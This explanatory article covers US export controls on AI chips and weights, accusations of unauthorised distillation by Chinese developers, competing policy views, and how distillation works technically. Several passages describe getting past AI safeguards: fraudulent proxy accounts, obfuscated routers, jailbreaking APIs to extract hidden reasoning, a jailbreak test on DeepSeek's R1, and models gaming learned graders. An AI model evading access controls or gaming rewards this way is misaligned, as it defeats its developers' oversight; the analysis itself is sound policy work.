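# Foreign access to frontier AI: distillation, export controls and use by authoritarian states

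## What is controlled and how a model can be copied

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, above all OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make most of them. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's efforts to match them, chiefly by restricting the sale of the chips that run such models. Chinese developers have trained their own models partly on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. This has raised the questions of whether distillation defeats the controls and whether it helps authoritarian states carry out cyber operations, disinformation and surveillance.

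Much of the evidence comes from people with a financial stake in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the Chinese firms they accuse of copying. Chip sellers lose business when Washington tightens export controls, and Chinese developers would like their own engineers to get the credit for their progress. Any of them may still be right, but their interests affect how much weight their claims deserve.

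### From chips to a service

The chips in question are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations side by side. The American company Nvidia is their best-known designer, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC runs most of the factories that can make the most advanced ones. Developers use thousands of these chips in data centres. This computing power is called compute, and engineers often measure it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to complete a run of that size. Ten thousand of them at full speed would need about four months, which is why the number of chips a country can buy matters so much.

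Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model does well, first at predicting enormous amounts of text and later at imitating good answers and completing tasks. This takes compute, data and considerable know-how, and it produces a file. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) estimated that the file for one of today's leading models is several terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary store-bought hard drive. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Whoever holds the file can run and alter the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make it.

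The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends requests through the API and receives answers, but the customer never sees the weights. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek, the Chinese company at the centre of much of this dispute, released its R1 model this way.

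### Five points of control

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get the government's permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods, software or know-how to a foreign country or person. In the United States, these rules cover both weapons and "dual-use" items, which are civilian products with military uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers the dual-use rules. It also chairs a process that includes the Defense, State and Energy departments, according to the same service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Other parts of the government may write the rules. When the Bureau announced its latest chip rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*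 (2026), it credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

These rules also apply inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there (roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident) counts as a "deemed export", so an American company may need a licence to share it with one of its own engineers.

A government can restrict five things to limit foreign access to frontier AI: chips, rented computing abroad, model weights, access to a running model, and the use of its outputs.

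Chips have been under US export controls the longest. The October 2022 rules were meant to make it harder for China to buy the best chips, to build and run supercomputers, and to make advanced chips of its own, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022). The most advanced chips remain off limits, but since 15 January 2026 officials have reviewed licence applications for some others, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

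A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them. For example, a data centre in Malaysia can buy the chips and a Chinese developer can use them over the internet, so the hardware never enters China. Many American lawmakers saw this as a loophole, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies to the hardware, not the rental contract.

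In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a separate export control on model weights, the file that contains the whole model. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule that included this control. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule then removed the entry for weights from the regulations, so at the end of 2026 American export law has no category for them.

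Companies mostly decide who can use a running model. Anthropic stated in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it does not sell its model Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. But for 18 days in June 2026, the US government required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this requirement as unprecedented.

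OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service both restrict the use of outputs to train competing models. Distillation as such is not illegal, as Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) points out, although American officials have told their Chinese counterparts that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. For now the clearest violation is a breach of contract, and the threat of a contract claim probably does little to deter a developer in China. A bill that a House committee advanced on 22 April 2026 would provide for a public list of the companies responsible and sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

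The controls are firmer on chips than on a model's answers, partly because chips are physical objects that have to be made and shipped. Answers are text, and an AI company's business is to provide as much of it as possible to people it doesn't know. Toner also told the senators that many of the steps that would block distillation would flag honest customers.

### Four routes to frontier capability

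A foreign government that wants a frontier model's capabilities may use an American model, which requires only an account rather than its own chips and researchers. If the company refuses customers from that country, a proxy reseller can supply access and hide the customer's identity. In China these resellers are called "transfer stations". Anthropic described one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. Because the user does not have a copy of the model, the company can monitor requests, refuse harmful ones and close the account, although Toner judges that companies have had mixed success at catching misuse.

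Distilling the American model takes more work, but it leaves the developer with a model of its own. The developer puts many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. Distillation is legitimate in itself, and Google uses it to make its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which breaks the terms or access rules set by the teacher's owner. American companies and officials also call this "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack".

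Toner told the Senate that nobody can steal a whole model by asking it questions, and that distillation works only as one part of a longer training process. It lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of its own work, most often by supplying training data that would otherwise be slow and expensive to produce. In one project that Reuters found among Chinese research papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They still needed an existing model to train on these examples, and used Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had built.

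Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made the same point in April 2026, writing that the copiers do not replicate the full capabilities of the American originals and instead make similar models to sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. This concession from the White House is more credible because its officials are arguing for a crackdown.

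The size of the boost is disputed. Toner thought it unlikely that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, but acknowledged that public information does not settle the question. Five months later, however, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Both accounts could describe the same technique, since a developer could rely on answers from American models at every stage and still need its own chips, engineers and base model.

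Stealing the weights is another matter, because the thief gets everything. It can run the model on its own machines, strip out the safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop harmful use) and build on the result, and the owner can neither watch nor switch it off. Toner called copying out a file of that size difficult but possible. She also listed thefts that have already happened:

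- In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal message channels and took details of how the company develops its technology.
- In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding took large volumes of confidential files while working at Google, many of them about its AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.
- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American AI companies.

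All three are serious, but none involved the weights of a frontier model. That is mildly reassuring at best, because a competent thief would keep a successful theft secret.

Finally, a state can do without the American companies by downloading an open-weight model or, if it has the chips and the people, building its own. Downloading a model requires no account, and nobody can later cut off the state's access to it. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. As for building a model, China has the people. Toner, who considers the country's AI scientists genuinely innovative, warned the senators against making policy on the assumption that Chinese advances rest on theft alone. Chips are harder for China to get, and the American controls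 are meant to keep them hard to get.

In practice, the routes overlap. A Chinese company may rent chips in Malaysia, distil an American model through a reseller by training its own model on the answers, and publish the weights. A security ministry in a third country can then download that model without involving any American seller that could be required to get a licence.

### Outline of dates

- 7 October 2022: the Commerce Department restricts China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking technology.
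- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers, and rattles American markets, as the Associated Press later recalled in Newsday.
- February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of unauthorised distillation, and OpenAI makes a similar charge against DeepSeek in a letter to a House committee, according to Defense One (2026).
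- 23 April 2026: Kratsios sends federal agencies a memorandum on "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign entities, listed as NSTM-4 in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation* (2026).
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to keep its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from all foreign nationals. It withdraws the order on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.
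- September 2026: the NSA, CISA and FBI publish their advisory, which names six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.
- 19 November 2026: the rule on overseas computing takes effect.

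## Four views of copying and export controls

Nobody in this dispute denies that AI developers train models on one another's answers. Even China's Commerce Ministry calls it common practice. People disagree about how much Chinese developers gain from it, whether the gain endangers anyone, and which American rules would help. Most of their arguments fall under four positions, and some people hold more than one. Anthropic, for example, argues both that copying defeats the chip controls and that chips matter most. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, agrees that chips matter most but thinks the alarm over distillation is overdone.

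### Copying defeats the controls

The chip controls exist to preserve an American lead. If a Chinese company can train on Claude's answers, it gets part of that lead without the chips that produced it. Anthropic made this complaint in February 2026. It also argued that Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, so observers are mistaken when they tend to credit an impressive Chinese model to clever engineering that has beaten the controls. Anthropic sees copying as a reason to tighten the chip controls, because taking capabilities at scale itself requires advanced chips.

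This argument is a little too convenient, because its proponents can credit export controls if Chinese models fall behind and copying if they catch up. Testing it would require a separate measure of how much copying contributes. Anthropic counted the exchanges with Claude but did not measure what the Chinese models learned from them.

Anthropic makes the case at length in *2028* (2026), a policy paper it released during President Trump's trip to China, as Sokhansanj noted in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026). Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close by distilling American models and by getting American chips, which they smuggle in or use in data centres abroad. It thinks Washington might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing both workarounds. At the time of writing, it put the lead at several months or more. The two workarounds together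 might therefore account for about a year, but Anthropic does not estimate how much of that comes from copying.

Anthropic argues that a year would matter so much mainly because of repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish others, which has limited how far they could go, and capable AI could remove that limit. The paper's other example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it. Anthropic also fears that a very close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly.

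A student model can also pick up a teacher's skills without its refusals, and Anthropic thinks the refusals are unlikely to survive. It cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules), compared with 8% for American reference models. The test doesn't establish that distillation caused the difference, because a company that had never used Claude could build an equally compliant model by leaving out safeguards.

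OpenAI complained in a letter to the House select committee on China eleven days before Anthropic went public with its own accusations. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The News quoted OpenAI as saying that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect the answers. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, gave the letter's subject as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI" in testimony to the same committee in April. OpenAI was presenting a breach of its access rules as a matter of national interest.

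The White House took up the argument that month. In his memorandum, Kratsios complained of lost guardrails as well as cheap imitations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The guardrails were meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which is a more political concern than bioweapons or hacking. He also warned the copyists that they were building on "fragile foundations" and should have little confidence in their models. The complaint and the warning are hard to fully reconcile, because unreliable copies might still take American customers but would be a poor basis for an army's software.

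The most careful statements of this view come from people who don't sell AI models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that copying partly circumvents the chip controls, and that Chinese companies will continue because they face almost no consequences if caught. The institute admits that experts disagree about how serious the threat is. It argues for acting anyway as a precaution, because it considers the copying large-scale theft whatever its present effect and thinks the harm could grow.

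One of its researchers, Theo Bearman, makes two further arguments with the forecaster Peter Wildeford in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. The first is that coding skill compounds, because a model that writes good software helps its owner build the next model. They also worry that copying could lower American companies' own standards. Several developers decide whether to release a model by asking how much danger it would add to what is already available. Once a poorly guarded Chinese copy is out, an American model adds less danger by that test, so its maker can justify a riskier release. I think the second argument is one of the better ones on this side, since it would hold even if copying did not help the Chinese army.

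Anthropic and OpenAI would want action even if copying posed no security risk. They spend billions on training and earn the money back through subscriptions and API fees. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, explains that a Chinese company undermines this business when it copies a model and gives it away.

### Chips decide the contest

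Chinese developers copy partly because they are short of computing power. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats copying as a response to this "large and growing deficit". On that basis, one can argue that the shortage matters most and that Washington should focus on preserving it. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the lack of advanced chips was the "central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI.

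In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from China the most efficient and direct way to stop an authoritarian government from building the most powerful models. His reasoning rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add compute and data. He argues that China makes too few advanced chips of its own, so it cannot build stronger models than the United States without American ones. Distillation lets China get more out of the chips it has and "partially" evades the bans. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier, but not level with it.

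Anthropic's policy paper disputes the claim that clever engineers can make up for missing chips. Better algorithms do get more out of each chip, but researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce those algorithms, so the side with more compute should also make more of the discoveries. Anthropic adds that executives at leading Chinese developers name the chip shortage as a chief constraint. Their testimony is useful, though executives whose models are behind have a strong incentive to blame the chip supply.

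Lambert, who has no stake in Claude, reached a similar ranking. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in February 2026, he wrote that copying helps Chinese developers but is not crucial, and that restricting chip sales would do far more than trying to stop copying. Part of his reason is that the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and earns a reward for success. The model has to produce those attempts itself, so a developer cannot take them from Claude, and producing them uses most of the computing.

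Lambert does not think that a distilled model must stay behind the model it learned from, however. Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus. He still thinks a Chinese model is unlikely to pass the American frontier that way. He also describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, because someone else's chips produce each answer. Getting into a forbidden API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors, so it is difficult to restrict chips effectively without also restricting access to the answers.

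As before, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies Amodei supports, but he rejects one measure that would directly help the company, a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. He acknowledges that the ban would shield American developers from competition and says it would do nothing about the dangers that worry him.

### Controls that strengthen China

Chip controls could also help the country they target. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier such as Huawei, which then gets the revenue and experience it needs to improve. A foreign business that cannot count on access to an American model has a reason to build on a Chinese one that nobody can switch off. On this view, the United States gains a few years but loses the customers whose spending funded its lead.

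Nvidia sells chips, so it has an obvious interest in that argument. So does its co-founder Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 and owned about 3.61% of the company, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Nvidia also benefits when many companies build on open models. Otherwise, as Lambert pointed out in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026), its sales would be dominated by a few giant customers that could design their own chips.

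In July 2026 Nvidia signed an open letter, organised by Microsoft, about restrictions on open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, had come close to the performance of American models, and that companies feared Washington would respond by restricting open models. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), warns against premature restrictions that "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 corporate signatories and considers the fear of restrictions reasonable after the government's June order against Claude Fable 5. But the letter mentions neither China nor chip exports, so Nvidia's signature commits the company only to the argument about models.

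Some evidence suggests that customers are moving to Chinese models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. By early September 2026, Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use there for 19 weeks in a row. OpenRouter's data leaves out what large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is a poor guide to the whole market. The controls are probably not the main reason for the shift, since American businesses can buy any American model and many choose Chinese ones because they are cheap.

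On chips, Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in its own industry years before the controls began, and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. The first point is the weaker one, because the controls could still have sped up a programme that began before them. In support of the second, Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Huawei could still be growing quickly on those figures, but they would be surprising if the controls were already producing a serious rival.

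Kevin Xu of the investment firm Interconnected Capital has applied the same reasoning to copying. If Chinese developers depend on answers from American models, they may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Cutting them off would widen the gap for a while and then force them to learn. Lambert, who relayed the argument, compared it to the debate over semiconductors. The argument depends on the assumption that copying teaches developers little, which may be wrong because working out how to use another model's answers is itself a research problem.

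David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). He has acknowledged that copying happens, saying in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

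### Distillation is ordinary practice

China gave its official reply on 9 September 2026, the day after the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their advisory. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson said that calling it an attack showed American anxiety and a double standard, and that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In the remarks that Chen and Li reported, the spokesperson did not address the fraudulent accounts or the disguised requests, which are what the American companies object to. The newspaper's complaint about the lack of published evidence was stronger. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data, but outsiders cannot check those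 records.

In May, Fudan University in Shanghai published a fuller defence, *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which credits Chinese progress to engineering that nobody could copy from a model's answers. DeepSeek, for example, redesigned the part of the network that keeps track of earlier text so that long documents take fewer computing resources to process, and it could not have learned how from Claude's answers. The Fudan memo attributes the American campaign to money, because a training run costing billions becomes a burden instead of an advantage if a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply. Supporters of sanctions describe the same commercial worry.

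But the memo also predicts that American measures could cause a sudden rise in costs late in training and a shortage of high-quality synthetic data (training text written by models). Developers would have little reason to fear losing American models if they weren't benefiting from them. The memo comes from a Chinese university that is arguing for Chinese originality, so this admission is fairly good evidence that the copying helps.

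Lambert accepts the accusation that Beijing rejects, although his position can sound like Beijing's. In *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026), he wrote that some Chinese developers are hacking or jailbreaking APIs to extract information the owners meant to hide, and that stopping them matters for keeping the American lead. He objects to calling this a "distillation attack" because the name makes a standard research method sound criminal, and he would rather call the conduct jailbreaking or abuse.

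The distinction matters because copying can be very indirect. Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to write examples, trains a small model on them to turn PDFs into clean text, runs many documents through it, and trains a new model on the result. A hastily drafted law might treat the new model as distilled from GPT. Lambert fears that vague legislation would drive American academics and small companies away from Chinese open-weight models, which have no ready substitute, while the Chinese developers carried on as before. He has an interest in this too. He has worked on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, which were made using distillation from both open and closed models, and his company signed the July letter.

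American companies are closer to him on this than their language suggests. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, separates "authorized" from "adversarial" distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed the July letter, which defends distillation and supports targeted action against unlawful extraction. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as alone in defending a business model that all three companies depend on, but Amodei, who did not sign the letter, agreed with its approach to distillation.

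### The charge of double standards

American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking. The Fudan paper brings up Anthropic's own record. A group of writers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had downloaded about 7 million pirated books, and in September 2025 it agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. So when Anthropic complained about copying a few months later, many people laughed. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) included the joke "How the turn tables" in its headline. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, asked how anyone dared "steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders". He later conceded in court that xAI had itself "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

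The critics' examples of American copying vary in quality. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early research models, were trained on the output of GPT models. Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese ones, but the makers of those Chinese models had published the weights for others to use. The Fudan paper also cites Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor. Cursor built it on the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted this only after developers found the Kimi model's name in its software. This was embarrassing, but Cursor had not distilled the model or evaded anyone's access restrictions.

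Pirated books are the closer comparison, and there the charge of hypocrisy is fair. It makes Anthropic's indignation hard to take seriously, but it doesn't answer the security argument, because Claude's answers would be just as useful to a security ministry if Anthropic had paid for every book. The charge should count when deciding what to forbid. A company that defends training on other people's text is badly placed to ask for a general rule against training on its own text, but it has a much better case against fake accounts.

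### Where the views part

Four factual disagreements lie under all this, and a person's answers to them largely determine which rules that person should want.

1. How much capability does copying transfer? Supporters of tough measures admit that they cannot say precisely. Just Security's case for sanctions concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside, and Wildeford and Bearman call its size disputed. Lambert adds that a teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse.

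2. Does copying replace chips? Anthropic says that it stretches a limited supply but still needs one. If a small number of chips is enough to copy well, the hardware controls lose much of their force. If reinforcement learning keeps demanding more compute, they should hold up better.

3. Can anyone close access? OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that technology could help solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Lambert thinks that fully stopping distillation is close to impossible while companies sell API access to their best models. Open-weight models are also becoming good enough to serve as teachers, as Lambert observed in *How distillation is used today*, so a developer shut out of Claude might simply learn from something else.

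4. Do states gain abilities they lacked? Chinese military buyers have sought systems built on DeepSeek's models, which shows demand. It does not show that the copied part of those models made the difference, or that the buyers could not have managed with an older model or an entirely home-grown one. Sokhansanj wants policymakers to ask how much distillation actually adds to the threat before they restrict anything. The answer may well differ between a hacking team, a propaganda office and a police force that already has cameras on every corner.

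## How distillation works and what it can transfer

What a student model can learn depends partly on how much of the teacher its developer can see. Anyone who holds a model's weights can see the probability it gives to every possible next word, while a paying customer usually gets only the words it produces. A Chinese developer can therefore use some forms of distillation on Claude or GPT, but others only on its own models or on open-weight ones.

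### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked at Google and wanted to move the abilities of a large, slow model into a small one that could serve many users cheaply. They started from the idea that the probabilities a good model assigns to wrong answers contain information. An image model shown a photograph of a BMW assigns a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", a difference that the label "BMW" alone doesn't include.

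A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so that the tiny ones grow large enough to affect training. The developer runs the teacher at a high temperature to get its probabilities $p_i$, runs the student at the same temperature to get $q_i$, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

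$$L = -\,T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; \lambda \log q_y^{(T=1)}$$

The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second term applies only when the right answer $y$ is known, and it shrinks as the student gives $y$ a higher probability at the ordinary temperature. A fairly low weight $\lambda$ on the second term worked best. The factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance, because a higher temperature would otherwise reduce the influence of the first.

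On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the examples they used for distillation. After they corrected a single setting, the smaller network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, even though it had never seen one in training. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities, which gave some 2s, for example, a small chance of being a 3.

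### Learning from text alone

A language model repeatedly assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and then picks one. A developer with the teacher's weights could apply the 2015 loss at every step, but a ChatGPT customer could not. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) explained that the service hid those probabilities. Lambert made the same point about today's APIs in Interconnects, and prefers to call what their customers do "synthetic data".

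What the customer can do is send a question $x$, collect the answer $y$, and adjust the student so that it becomes more likely to write that answer itself:

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns to the token $y_t$ given the question and the earlier tokens. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the teacher's answer. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning and use the same formula when people write the answers.

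With unlimited answers, the customer would end up with the same student as someone who could see the probabilities. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, therefore treats the two methods as having the same objective. But text is a much noisier way to reach it. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Its owner can read those numbers directly. The customer sees only one word each time, and would have to ask about a hundred times to estimate the first figure to within ten points. The answers also diverge after a few words, so the customer rarely sees the teacher choose a next word after exactly the same text twice.

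### Four uses of a teacher

The simplest approach is to ask the model for finished answers. Lambert puts the usual scale at around a million prompts with good answers. Developers filter what they collect, often through rejection sampling, which means asking for several answers to each question and keeping only those that pass a check.

On hard problems, a student model learns much less from the final answer than from the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, which gives the student almost nothing to imitate. On maths competitions from 2024, DeepSeek's R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The student can learn from all of those tokens, including the points where R1 goes back to correct a mistake. American companies therefore tend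 to hide the traces. Google stopped showing Gemini's, and Lambert thinks the reason was probably fear of distillation. He also thinks that copyists still get the traces by making the API behave in ways its owner did not intend, and that the data would be very hard to train on without them.

A teacher model can also grade the student's work. Reinforcement learning needs a way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. A simple rule is enough for a maths problem with a known answer or a program with tests, but there is no such rule for judging an essay. For tasks like this, DeepSeek used its own V3 model. It showed V3 pairs of answers and asked four times which was better, shuffling the order in case V3 favoured whichever came first, and kept the pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a separate grader on 66,000 pairs.

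Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude for grading too. Lambert doubts that this achieved much, because graders are messy and nobody can afford to consult one of the strongest models throughout a training run. DeepSeek's procedure with V3 suggests that a developer could spend less by buying a limited number of judgments and training a grader on them. But a model trained with such graders for too long may find ways to score well without doing the task any better, so DeepSeek used them for only 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training.

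The fourth use of a teacher model is to write exercises for the student. Gudibande and colleagues started with ten questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia, showed ChatGPT five examples at a time, and had it write 6,000 more. An exercise for reinforcement learning also needs an environment to work in, such as a software project the model can edit, and a reliable way to check the result. Lambert says that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part of the job, especially prompts with carefully designed environments. If so, exercises may become the most valuable thing a teacher can supply. They would also be the hardest to trace, because the student would train on its own attempts rather than the teacher's words.

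### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student trained only on its teacher's answers learns only from situations the teacher gets into, and these rarely include a beginner's mistakes. Once the student makes such a mistake, it is in a situation its training didn't cover, so its next step is more likely to be wrong too, and the errors compound over a long answer. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will seldom reach. Reinforcement learning is more like playing many games without a coach and being told only who won.

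On-policy distillation adds the coach. Researchers described it for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), and it works like this:

1. The student writes its own attempt at a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt without writing anything, and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
3. The developer compares the two models' probabilities, which gives every token a score.
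4. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

In its most common version, as *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) sets it out, the score is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability and $\pi_\theta$ the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the score is about −3.9, a heavy penalty. Averaged over the student's attempts, the penalty is a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically.

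In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model was asked about ice cubes in a frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model's probabilities penalised the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning, but hardly penalised the wrong answer, which was predictable from that reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning would only have recorded that the student failed.

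The finer feedback makes training much more efficient. Alibaba's Qwen team started with a student that had already trained on a teacher's answers and scored 55.0% on AIME, an American school mathematics competition that developers use as a test. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

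However, Alibaba owned the teacher. To use Claude in the same way, a developer would need Anthropic to return the probability Claude gives to every token of the student's text, which ordinary customers don't get. A customer could ask Claude to comment on the student's attempts in words, but that is grading again, with far less information per attempt. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute any of its probabilities. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares the teacher and student on the student's 16 most likely tokens at each step, which is easy with the teacher's weights but impossible with its text alone.

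Even an open-weight teacher works best if it resembles the student. Models from different families often divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared directly. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* addresses this problem, while *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) avoids it by using a teacher and student from the same family. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which replacing the teacher showed how sensitive the method is to a mismatch between the two models.

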